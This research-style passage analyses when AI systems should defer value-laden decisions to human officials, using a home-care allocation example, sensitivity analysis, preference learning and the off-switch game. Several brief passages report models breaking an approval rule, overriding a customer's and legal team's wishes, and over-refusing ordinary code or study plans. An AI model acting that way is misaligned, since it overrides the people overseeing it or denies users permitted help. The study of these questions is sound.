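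An error-based rule would miss the conflict between A and B when the scores are exact. A test that varied only the weights would miss the doubt about H, because the weightings agree at any single estimate of H's benefit. A programme that used only one of these rules would therefore sometimes act when it should ask first.

### Whether a system could learn to pass on value-laden cases

A defender of learning to defer could reply that the training data can include value judgements. The right answer could be defined as whatever the official who would take over decides, instead of by a formula. The official is then always right, and the deferral rule becomes Chow's rule, with the cost of asking as the rejection cost. The system hands over whenever it can't predict what the official would do. If the official chooses B in 60 per cent of cases like this one and asking costs 0.2, the system asks.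 Nobody has to list criteria or agree on a plausible set. The system could also learn considerations that the designers left out, such as officials' reluctance to separate couples.

I think this reply works when one person has the authority to decide and the aim is to respect that person's judgement, as with a system that works for a single user. Its weakness is that the system measures how predictable the official is. An official who always puts benefit first is perfectly predictable, so the system gives B the place without asking, even though a nurse would reasonably have chosen A.

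The problem can also grow over time. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026) describes a team of language-model agents that, when they defer to an expert, treat the expert's answer as authoritative and train on it. That is sensible if the expert knows the right answer. But in the home-care case, each answer would make the system better at predicting the official and less likely to ask again. The system could end up applying one official's weights to everyone, even though no public body had adopted them.

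If the training data come from a group of officials, a different problem appears. Suppose 70 per cent of them would choose B and 30 per cent would choose A, and the recorded right answer is the choice of whichever official handled the case. A system that always predicts B matches the record 70 per cent of the time. A second official, picked at random from the same group, matches it less often:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

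Judged against the training data, the system is therefore more accurate than a human, so it keeps the case. For any split among the officials, it is at least as accurate. If a share s of them would choose B, the second official agrees with the record with probability s² + (1 − s)², which never exceeds the system's accuracy, the larger of s and 1 − s. At an even split the two are equally accurate, and any penalty for asking leads the system to keep the case, so it keeps the cases that divide the officials most.

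The reply works better if the right answer is the considered verdict of an authorised panel. An official who has sat with the panel might predict its verdict in 80 per cent of close cases, and the system in 55 per cent, so the system would defer to the official. But the official is then an expert on what the panel thinks, and the panel has already settled the disagreement about values.

### When the data record disagreement as noise

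Training data often don't show that people disagreed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) explains that dataset builders have traditionally assumed each item has one correct label and removed disagreement by combining the answers. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, note that the usual ways of combining labels treat disagreements as errors.

A majority vote can make a divided group look certain. Suppose 60 per cent of assessors would choose B over A, and the dataset records the majority choice of a panel drawn at random. The recorded label is B in about 65 per cent of such cases with panels of three, and in about 85 per cent with panels of 25. A system that learned these frequencies and used a rejection cost of 0.2 would ask for help with panels of three but not with panels of 25, even though the assessors disagree just as much in both cases.

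Some disagreement is noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses that word for differences caused by lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes in running the study, and distinguishes them from differences that come from people's beliefs and experience. Collecting more answers can help distinguish the two. According to *What Majority Labels Hide*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people still disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another as the number of ratings grew, which noise alone cannot explain. Experts disagree for reasons other than noise too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns safety testing of AI for mental health, describes experts' disagreements as normative and traces them to different professional frameworks.

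Ivey and colleagues' method uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic disagreement. On synthetic data, it recovered the truth better than traditional methods. A home-care programme could at least keep every assessor's choice and role. If nurses mostly chose A and planners mostly chose B, the designers would see a split by role that is lost in a majority label.

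### What high entropy cannot show

Suppose the programme keeps all the individual choices, and a system trained on them gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. A natural idea is to defer whenever the system is this undecided. The usual measure of indecision is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the options. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1 bit, the highest possible for two options, and 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.47. *Perplexity*, which engineers use for language models, is a closely related measure.

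Wang points out that an even split can reflect missing information, equally good options or a hard choice, and this applies to all such measures. The entropy is 1 bit in all three cases, but the programme should look for the missing score in the first, pick either applicant in the second, and consider asking an official in the third, where the applicants are incommensurable.

It doesn't help much to separate uncertainty that more training data would remove from uncertainty that would remain. If half the officials choose A and half choose B, collecting more of their decisions will not change the split, so the system would put their disagreement in the same category as ordinary chance, such as whether someone slips on ice.

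The small-improvement test can reveal more than the entropy does. Adding a few weeks to B's wait should move nearly all the probability to B if the applicants are equally good, but not if the system is uncertain how to weigh need against benefit. If the system is only missing A's expected benefit, supplying that figure should resolve the uncertainty. Both checks work only if the system's probabilities follow the merits, and a system trained to imitate past choices may respond differently.

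Low entropy is not a reliable sign of agreement either. A system trained on the decisions of an official who always favours benefit, or on the majority votes of large panels, may give B a probability of 0.95 in the cases where people disagree about values.

### Varying the scores, then the weights, then both

When the system has explicit scores and weights, it can separate the two sources of doubt directly:

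1. Hold the weights fixed and vary the scores over their plausible ranges.
2. Hold the scores at their best estimates and vary the weights across W.
3. Vary both together.

Suppose A's expected benefit could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, with 0.4 as the best estimate, and each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5.

| What varies | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| A's benefit, with need-heavy weights | 100% | 0% |
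| A's benefit, with equal weights | 25% | 75% |
| A's benefit, with benefit-heavy weights | 0% | 100% |
| The weights, with A's benefit at 0.4 | 30% | 70% |
| Both | 33% | 67% |

Another assessment of A would not satisfy everyone, as the rows above the last one show, though a designer who saw only the last row might order one. Whatever it found, people with need-heavy weights would choose A and people with benefit-heavy weights would choose B. The doubt about A's benefit matters to people whose weights lie in between. It could also affect a system that acts on a 65 per cent majority of weightings, because at a benefit of 0.6 about 73 per cent of them would favour A.

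The result of varying the scores depends on where the designers fix the weights. If they had used only the need-heavy weighting, the doubt about A's benefit would have seemed irrelevant. It is therefore better to repeat this step at every corner of W. (SMAA's confidence factors do something similar at each option's central weights.)

If the designers fix the weights at a single point, they also need the combined run, because small uncertainties in the weights and in a score can together reverse a verdict that neither would reverse alone. Suppose the programme requires every weight to be at least 0.31, and A's benefit is between 0.35 and 0.45. B wins throughout that range if the weights are equal, and under every weighting in W if A's benefit is 0.4. But if A's benefit is 0.45 and the weights are (0.38, 0.31, 0.31), A wins by 0.0125. The programme should check A's benefit score in this case,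 because if it is really 0.4, the weightings agree and B gets the place.

Decision analysts already use similar procedures. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020), a case study of a port, first let each score vary by 10 per cent with the weights constant, and later varied the weights too. One option generally ranked first. It would lose only if the weight on cost exceeded the combined weight on local jobs, customer satisfaction and two measures of queuing. That condition is more useful to an official than a percentage, because it shows which value judgement the choice depends on.

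*Reliability-Based Approach to Multicriteria Decision Analysis for Water Resources* varies scores and weights together, then uses rank correlations to find which inputs matter most. This takes less work than varying them in separate runs. But deciding whether to defer also requires knowing whether better scores could make the weightings agree, which can't be determined from a list of influential inputs.

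### Patients' preferences and clinical evidence

*Estimating the value of medical treatments to patients* applied all three steps to a choice between antidepressants. It compared three hypothetical drugs and a placebo on the chance of response, the chance of remission, side effects and severe side effects. The weights came from a group of 100 resampled from an earlier patient panel. Drugs A and B each had trial data from 7,000 patients, while the new drug C had data from only 100. With patients' weights, C scored 0.54, A and B each scored 0.51, and the placebo scored 0.15.

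The study measured doubt as the *rank-reversal probability*, the share of 10,000 draws in which the option with the highest average score did not rank first.

| Weights | What varied | Rank-reversal probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' | Weights and clinical evidence | 27% |
| Patients' | Weights only | 18% |
| Patients' | Clinical evidence only | 41% |
| Experts' | Clinical evidence only | 49% |
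| Spread evenly over all possible values | Weights and clinical evidence | 61% |

Varying the clinical evidence produced more reversals than varying the patients' weights. Based on these figures, a larger trial of drug C would do more to settle the choice than a larger survey of patients.

This comparison may be unreliable. With patients' weights, varying only the clinical evidence produced more reversals than varying everything, which is odd. In the evidence-only run, the average scores of A and B rose to 0.54 while C's rose only to 0.55, so C's lead shrank from about 0.03 to 0.01. Fixing the weights at their averages should not have changed the average scores, so the runs probably differed in some other way, and the 41 per cent may be too high.

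The other reason matters more for deferral. The simulation resampled the group of 100 patients each time, and the resulting weights varied by only 0.02 to 0.04. This variation reflects uncertainty in the *average* weights, not how much patients differed from one another. Patients can disagree strongly even when their average is stable, so the 18 per cent is weak evidence of how often two patients would want different drugs.

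The study contains one large disagreement about values. Patients gave response to treatment a weight of 0.46 and remission 0.19, while five clinical experts gave response 0.01 and remission 0.69. Yet drug C came first under the patients' average weights and tied with A, at 0.67, under the experts'. A system therefore has little reason to ask which group is right, because C is the best choice or very close to it under either set of weights. To find the patients who should be asked, a designer would have to rerun the simulation with each patient's own weights and look for those who would do clearly better on A or B.

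## Detecting value disagreement in language models

A designer can rerun the drug comparison with each patient's weights because those weights are numbers, but a language model usually has no such numbers to change. Suppose the home-care programme gives a language model the applicants' files and two principles: help the people in greatest need, and put care where it does the most good. If the model recommends A, nobody can rerun it with slightly less weight on need, because the principles contain no weights.

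Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that the instruction to be helpful and harmless names two aims that can conflict but doesn't settle which has priority. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), the people or models that label training examples settle such conflicts case by case. Wang notes that developers fix the resulting trade-offs during training. When the model recommends A, the trade-off is already somewhere in its parameters, and the programme can only study it indirectly.

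| Substitute for varying the weights | What goes in | What counts as disagreement | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging by one principle at a time | Two answers and a list of principles | Principles favour different answers | A vague principle, or a judge's bias |
| Prompting with different priorities | One case and several instructions about what matters most | The choice changes with the instruction | Wording, or chance |
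| Comparing several models | One case, given to each model | The models' answers differ | Differences in ability, training or safety filters |
| Learning a distribution | Many people's choices between answers | An answer's predicted scores are widely spread | Careless labels, unclear requests or matters of taste |

### Judging answers by one principle at a time

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. For each pair, they asked GPT-4o which answer better followed each of 21 principles, one principle at a time. GPT-4o could also answer that neither did.

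The principles are in *consensus* if at least one favours one answer and none favours the other, in *conflict* if two of them favour different answers, and in *indifference* if none favours either. They conflicted on between 15 and 20 per cent of the pairs.

When the principles were in consensus on one answer, the human labellers still chose the other in 28.9 per cent of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Some may be, but a labeller could also have had a good reason that the list of principles left out, or GPT-4o could have misread a principle.

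The choice of judge matters, because another judge would probably have found conflicts in different pairs. When asked for its overall preference, GPT-4o went against the consensus in less than 1 per cent of cases, as expected, because its own judgements had defined that consensus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3 per cent of cases in HH-RLHF, and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6 per cent.

Buyl and colleagues also estimated how strongly the labellers prioritised each principle. They looked at pairs where two principles conflicted, recorded which one matched the human choice, and fitted a priority number *u* to each principle:

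P(the choice matches principle 1 over principle 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

If u₁ is 1 higher than u₂, the choice matches principle 1 about 73 per cent of the time. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty had the highest priorities. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had low priorities, which fits this part of the dataset's focus on avoiding harm.

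These numbers measure how often a principle prevails, not how much a given gain is worth, so they aren't the missing weights. A principle might prevail often only because the answers in the dataset differ greatly on it. The numbers also pool all the labellers, so a designer can't use them to find the range of weightings that different people would accept.

### When principles conflict but the weightings agree

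Wang points out that a conflict between principles, in Buyl and colleagues' sense, means little more than that neither answer dominates the other. This happens in easy choices as well as hard ones, so a system that defers whenever its principles conflict would also defer in some easy cases. Applicant D, for example, had waited longest but was never close to winning under a reasonable weighting.

The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose someone with chest pain asks whether to wait until morning. One answer tells them to call an ambulance, and scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.4 on reassurance. The other tells them not to worry, and scores 0.1 and 0.6. If accuracy has a weight of w and reassurance has the rest, the first answer's lead is

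0.8w − 0.2(1 − w) = w − 0.2

The first answer ranks higher whenever accuracy gets more than a fifth of the weight, as it would under any reasonable weighting in an emergency. A system that deferred because the two principles conflict would needlessly delay urgent advice.

Weightings can disagree only if principles do, because an answer that does at least as well on every principle never scores lower under any weighting. If GPT-4o judged the pairs correctly and a weighted sum is a suitable way to combine the principles, a value-disagreement rule would therefore defer on at most 15 to 20 per cent of Buyl and colleagues' pairs, and perhaps on far fewer.

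To find out how many, a designer would need to know which answer is better on each principle and by how much. The designer could then test the scores against a plausible set of weightings, as in the home-care case. A conflict between principles is a sensible reason to run this second test, but not to send the case to a person.

### Prompting with different priorities

A programme could instead give the model the same files several times, each time with a different instruction about what matters most. If the model chooses A when told to prioritise need and B when told to prioritise benefit, the choice seems to depend on values.

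However, instructions this blunt resemble weightings that put all the weight on one criterion, so they will produce different choices in nearly every case where the principles conflict. A milder instruction, such as "need matters somewhat more than benefit", is closer to a reasonable weighting, but nobody knows how much weight the model gives to "somewhat".

The model's choice may also depend on wording that has nothing to do with values. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models on three simulated dilemmas. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak and must intervene or wait for a legal review. In the second, an agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of the cost. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks about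 its data policy, and the agent can answer directly or send a link.

One study tested nine models on five paraphrases of each dilemma at five levels of stakes, running each combination 100 times. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. Repeating the same prompt often changed the answer too. In the data-policy dilemma, six models typically chose each option at least a quarter of the time.

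A programme should write several versions of each instruction and run each one many times. With only one wording for each priority, it could easily mistake the effects of wording or chance for a conflict of values. If the model chooses A in about 90 per cent of runs under every need-first wording and in about 10 per cent under every benefit-first wording, the change in priority probably explains the difference. If the rate varies from 5 to 95 per cent among the need-first wordings alone, the test can't show whether the priorities affect the model's choice.

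The programme should also include easy cases as controls. Libert and colleagues wrote versions of each dilemma in which everyone affected preferred the same option and the relevant authorities had approved it. In the data-policy dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose that option only about 72 per cent of the time. It sometimes insisted on giving the details even after the legal team had warned of errors in the documents and the customer had asked for the link. GPT-5.4 chose the agreed option every time, although its choices in the original dilemma were unstable. In the home-care programme, a choice between B and C would be a control, because the model should choose B whatever the instruction.

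Results may not carry over from one set-up to another. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that models have structured priorities when values conflict, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a collection of 4,335 value-conflict tasks for AI agents, adds that the software around a model affects its behaviour. The programme should therefore run its tests in the software it will use.

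### Comparing several models

Another approach is to give the same case to models from different companies and see whether they respond differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

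Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used this range to score the models' answers. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, calculated it for each of the request's two values, and used the larger figure. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when half the models score 1 and half score 4.

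Of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of them. The requests were designed to force trade-offs, so these figures don't show how often models would disagree in ordinary use. The scores measure emphasis, so two models could emphasise a value such as need to different degrees but still recommend the same option.

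Zhang and colleagues then checked OpenAI's models against the company's *model spec*, which sets out how they should behave. The share of requests on which all five models broke the spec rose from 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least to 9.7 per cent where they disagreed most. When models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules may conflict. For example, refusing a risky but possibly legitimate research question can violate an instruction to assume good intentions, while answering it can violate a safety rule.

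Other disagreements had little to do with values. Claude 4 Opus refused to suggest a study plan for synthetic biology because of a safety filter that Claude 4 Sonnet didn't have. Some larger models refused to write ordinary Rust code because it used a language feature called "unsafe". A person who received these cases would be correcting mistakes rather than weighing values.

The check also used three language models as judges, and each pair agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to different readings of the spec. The disagreements can therefore help the spec's writers find unclear passages, but they make the violation rates less certain.

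Agreement between models is even harder to interpret, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so using better models may not reduce the correlation.

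These studies concern facts, but something similar seems to happen with values. Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the 21 principles in broadly similar ways. Yet on HH-RLHF, each ordered 35 to 53 per cent of the pairs of principles differently from the human labellers. If all three recommended A, the programme would have little reason to conclude that nurses and planners would agree.

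Nobody selects commercial models to cover the range of reasonable views, so they may give different answers for irrelevant reasons and the same answer when people disagree. A group of them is therefore no substitute for Wang's ensemble of deliberately chosen weightings. The scoring method of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues may be more useful than their comparison of models, because a designer could adapt it to produce the graded scores needed to test weightings.

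### Learning a distribution of preferences

Developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between answers, then train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models usually give each answer a single score, even if the people who made the choices disagreed.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, under standard training, this number ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university applications, and most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose that reading about the grant takes 1 point from each wealthier user and gives 10 points to each low-income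 user. If 80 per cent of users are wealthier, mentioning the grant raises the average by 1.2 points. But users choose the answer without the grant in 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

Their alternative is to learn a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It then estimates the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b as

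P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

The standard deviations contain information that an even split or high entropy does not. Suppose two answers have the same mean, so the model predicts a 50–50 split, and a small improvement to one answer raises its mean by 0.1. If both standard deviations are 0.05, the predicted share who prefer the improved answer rises to 92 per cent, as it should if the answers were about equally good. If both are 1, it rises only to 53 per cent. This comparison resembles the small-improvement test, although careless labelling can also produce a large standard deviation.

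Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which labellers judged one half of the data by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from the range of scores for each answer. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined share shows that the method detected a conflict between the two aims, although its input did not indicate that there were two.

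A second version, which predicts probabilities for a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The same share, 0.53, therefore came from mixed aims in one version and a single aim in the other. No fixed cut-off can identify a conflict of values, so a programme would have to compare its results with results from data known to reflect a single aim.

Later work gives more reason for caution about treating a wide range as a sign of conflicting values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Preferences diverged in about 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. In samples of the diverging pairs, answer length contributed to 38 and 44 per cent of the disagreements, and unclear requests to about a fifth. Disagreements over whether to refuse on safety grounds, which look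 more like conflicts of values, made up 16 per cent of one sample and none of the other.

Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. Models that learned a distribution were better at distinguishing the two cases, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if a system sent every disagreement to an official, most of its questions would be about length, format and taste. When a request is unclear, the system should ask the user what they meant.

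### Whether models hand over value conflicts

A programme might instead let the model decide when to ask. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave models a series of decisions. For each one, the model predicted what a person would choose, then either acted on its prediction or passed the decision to a human. One set of cases came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident.

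The six models that took this part of the test handed over between 68 and 100 per cent of the dilemmas. Most handed over a similar share whether or not they were told how predictable the human choice was. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that the models recognised that these dilemmas have no objectively correct answer.

The results allow other explanations. Llama 3.3 handed over nearly all the dilemmas, but it also tended to hand over ordinary tasks such as loan applications and hotel bookings, so it may simply be cautious. By contrast, Qwen3.5-9B usually acted in the ordinary tasks unless its chance of being right was close to 50 per cent, yet it handed over about 70 per cent of the dilemmas.

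Even that could be a response to likely error. The models correctly predicted people's choices in at most about 71 per cent of the dilemmas. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as asking, a model following an error-based rule defers whenever its accuracy is below 75 per cent, so it would have deferred in these cases too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need dilemmas in which the model can predict the person's choice with near certainty but other reasonable people would choose differently. They would also need easy trade-offs to check that the model doesn't defer on everything that sounds moral.

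*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used scenarios in which following a rule to wait for written approval would cause a loss to someone who wasn't present. The model GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to prevent the loss in about a quarter of cases, whether or not it could contact the approver instead (27 and 24 per cent). Contacting the approver would have come too late to prevent the loss, so there may have been good reason not to choose it. Still, the result suggests that adding an "ask a human" option doesn't by itself change what a model does.

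### A proposal to detect, classify, adjudicate and disclose

Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, propose building the handling of value conflicts into the software around a model. Their system would estimate how well each possible answer does on four values: truth, meaning, fitness for the task, and grace, which means concern for the person's dignity. It would then take four steps:

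1. *Detect* a conflict when improving one value by a set amount would reduce another by a set amount, with enough confidence in both estimates.
2. *Classify* the conflict by checking whether better evidence or measurement would remove it. If so, engineers should fix the measurement. If not, or if the system can't tell, it treats the conflict as one of values.
3. *Adjudicate* by ruling out answers that break fixed constraints, then choosing the one with the highest expected choiceworthiness.
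4. *Disclose* the trade-off and the rule that settled it, and keep a record for auditors.

If a small change in the weights or credences would reverse the choice, the system should treat the options as incommensurable. It would then say that the answer is indeterminate and either offer a short list of options or pass the decision on.

The classification step is the most useful part of the proposal because it separates doubt about scores from doubt about weights before anyone tries to resolve the conflict. The minimum amounts in the detection step also prevent the system from reacting to negligible differences. With a minimum of 0.1, the system would still flag the chest-pain case, but checking small changes in the weights would then usually show that the choice is secure.

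That check can miss disagreement. If the home-care system starts from the need-heavy weighting, moving 0.05 of weight from need to benefit still leaves A ahead by 0.05. The system would choose A, even though the benefit-heavy weighting is also reasonable and favours B. The check could also wrongly classify two almost equally good options as incommensurable, since a small change in weights reverses that choice too. Testing every plausible weighting would solve the first problem, but only if someone has decided which weightings are plausible.

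For the adjudication step, Hughes and Nguyen suggest rescaling each moral theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the permitted answers. They also state that with two answers, changing the credences in two theories from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 can reverse the choice, but their rescaling rules this out. Without rescaling, the choice can reverse if the gap between the two answers' scores is much larger under the second theory than under the first. Rescaling gives each theory's higher-ranked answer a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. The first theory's higher-ranked answer then wins by 0.7 to 0.3, and the choice can't reverse until that theory's credence falls below one half.

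Hughes and Nguyen describe a small benchmark with five types of conflict, including a choice between a blunt and a gently worded prognosis. The benchmark tests whether a system follows their procedure. They leave comparison with independent human judgements to future work. They report no results for any system, so nobody yet knows whether a language model can estimate the four values reliably enough for the first step to work.

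## What the human reviewer receives, adds and costs

A system that passes a decision on has to give the reviewer useful information. If the official in the home-care programme gets only the two applications, they must repeat a comparison the system has already made, but a ranking with B at the top seems to leave them little to decide.

### A file that shows the disagreement

By the time it defers, the system has already calculated most of what the official needs.

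| Item | Entry for this case |
|---|---|
| Still in contention | A and B. C trails both on every criterion. |
| What divides them | A leads by 0.4 on need. B leads by 0.4 on expected benefit and 0.1 on waiting time. |
| Where the verdict flips | If waiting time has a weight of 0.3, A wins once need has more than about 0.39 and benefit less than 0.31. |
| Most that each choice could lose | 0.15 for A, 0.09 for B |
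| Score worth checking | A's expected benefit. At 0.7 or more, A wins or ties under every weighting in W. |
| If nobody answers in time | The programme's published default, and the date it takes effect |

The flip point turns an abstract disagreement into a question the official can answer: should going from least to greatest need count for about a quarter more than going from least to greatest expected benefit? For each applicant, the file could also give the typical weights of someone who would choose that applicant.

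The material given to the reviewer should not contain a recommendation that looks neutral. Option B is favoured by equal weights and by 70 per cent of the weightings, and it has the smaller possible loss. An official who saw these figures together might conclude that the system had settled the matter, but all three depend on the designers' choices, and a nurse could reasonably prefer A. If the programme includes such figures, it should print the assumption behind each one beside it.

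How an AI presents a case to a reviewer matters because people respond to reasons as well as to answers. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested 165 people on trolley-type moral dilemmas. Before answering, some participants heard a supposed AI give a bare answer, some heard it give an answer with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning, and some heard six actors all give the same answer. On most of the dilemmas, these answers went against what people normally choose. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, the scores were 1.56 for bare answers, 1.23 for answers with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. The supposed AI was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice, so its reasons could not respond to what participants said.

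The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. So a form with B already ticked would be a poor way to ask an open question. The programme should list the applicants in random order and make both choices equally easy to record.

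### What an official can add

Sometimes the official knows, or can find out, what the affected people care about. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who has had bad experiences with such drugs and is worried about bleeding. That worry may not fit any category in the system's data. In the home care case, the official could learn about similar concerns with a phone call. If A would rather wait than have strangers in the house, the official can give the place to B without weighing need against benefit.

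When both applicants want the place and several weightings are permissible, the official contributes authority, provided that a body entitled to set the weights has delegated it. The official can also answer for the result. Pozzi and colleagues link accountability to the ability to reconstruct for patients the reasons behind a decision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reviews studies in which people often judged AI advice on moral questions to be more balanced or empathetic than human advice, yet remained reluctant to hand moral authority to machines. This is a reason to have a person decide, but only if the person can explain the decision, because an official who can say only "I had to pick one" gives the losing applicant no more explanation than a lottery would.

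The official may also find an option that nobody had listed. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) shows mathematically why looking for one can be worthwhile. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and think they can only split it or fight over it. After talking, they learn that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want.

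London and Mohseni call this *value refinement*. Someone takes an option, such as "split the orange", and distinguishes versions of it that they had not considered. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values of two versions, and let q be the probability of the first version if the person chose the original option without distinguishing them. The central theorem makes two assumptions:

- The current value of the option equals its expected value after refinement, so U = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. The person doesn't expect refinement to make the option look better or worse on average.
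- There is some chance that the two versions differ in value.

If refinement has no cost, refining the option a person currently ranks highest raises the expected value of their best option. Suppose an option is worth 0.6 because it could be either of two equally likely versions, worth 0.5 and 0.7. Someone who can tell them apart chooses the better version and gains 0.1. When each round of refinement has a cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the best policy is to continue while the next expected gain is at least the cost. In this example, a cost of 0.15 would exceed the gain of 0.1, so refinement wouldn't be worth starting.

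Another of their theorems concerns dilemmas in which each of two options is better on one value. Refinement has some chance, possibly as low as one in a thousand, of revealing a version that is at least as good as everything else on both values and better on one. If it does, nobody has to decide how the values compare. The theorem requires only that the person assigns positive probability to a range of outcomes in which such a version exists.

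A new option can remove the need to defer without being the best on every criterion. Suppose the official learns that A mainly needs help in the mornings and B in the evenings, so one carer could visit both. Suppose also that this arrangement scores 0.85 on need, 0.75 on benefit and 0.50 on waiting time. It is behind A on need and behind B on the other two criteria, but it has the highest total at all six corners of W, by between 0.005 and 0.08, so the conflict over the weights remains but no longer affects the decision.

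A system could also propose versions of an option and score them, so these theorems don't show that the search needs a human. An official's advantage is mainly practical, since families may mention things on the phone that no form covers.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the best-known formal argument for deferring to a person. Their robot's purpose is to serve a human, but it is unsure how much the human would value a plan. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off. The plan is worth U to the human and switching off is worth 0. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, the robot's gain from waiting is

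Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

A fully rational human allows the plan exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Suppose the home-care system plans to give the place to B, and an official who stops it would give the place to A. The plan is worth 0.15 more than the alternative under the benefit-heavy weighting and 0.09 less under the need-heavy one. If each weighting has a 0.5 probability of being correct, acting at once is worth 0.03 more on average than giving the place to A. Waiting for an official who always chooses correctly adds another 0.045, the same value we calculated earlier for a reliable answer.

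If the official chooses correctly with probability p, waiting is worth 0.12p − 0.045. That exceeds 0.03 only if p is above 62.5 per cent. If the review reduces that value by 0.02, the official has to be right more than 79 per cent of the time. The official also has to be more accurate when the system is more confident. If the system gives the benefit-heavy weighting a probability of 0.9, waiting is better only if the official is right at least about 94 per cent of the time, even if the review has no such effect.

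Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the human's approval rises as the plan gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions track the plan's value. The second is the expected loss if the human overruled the robot at random. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, the first term is tiny because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

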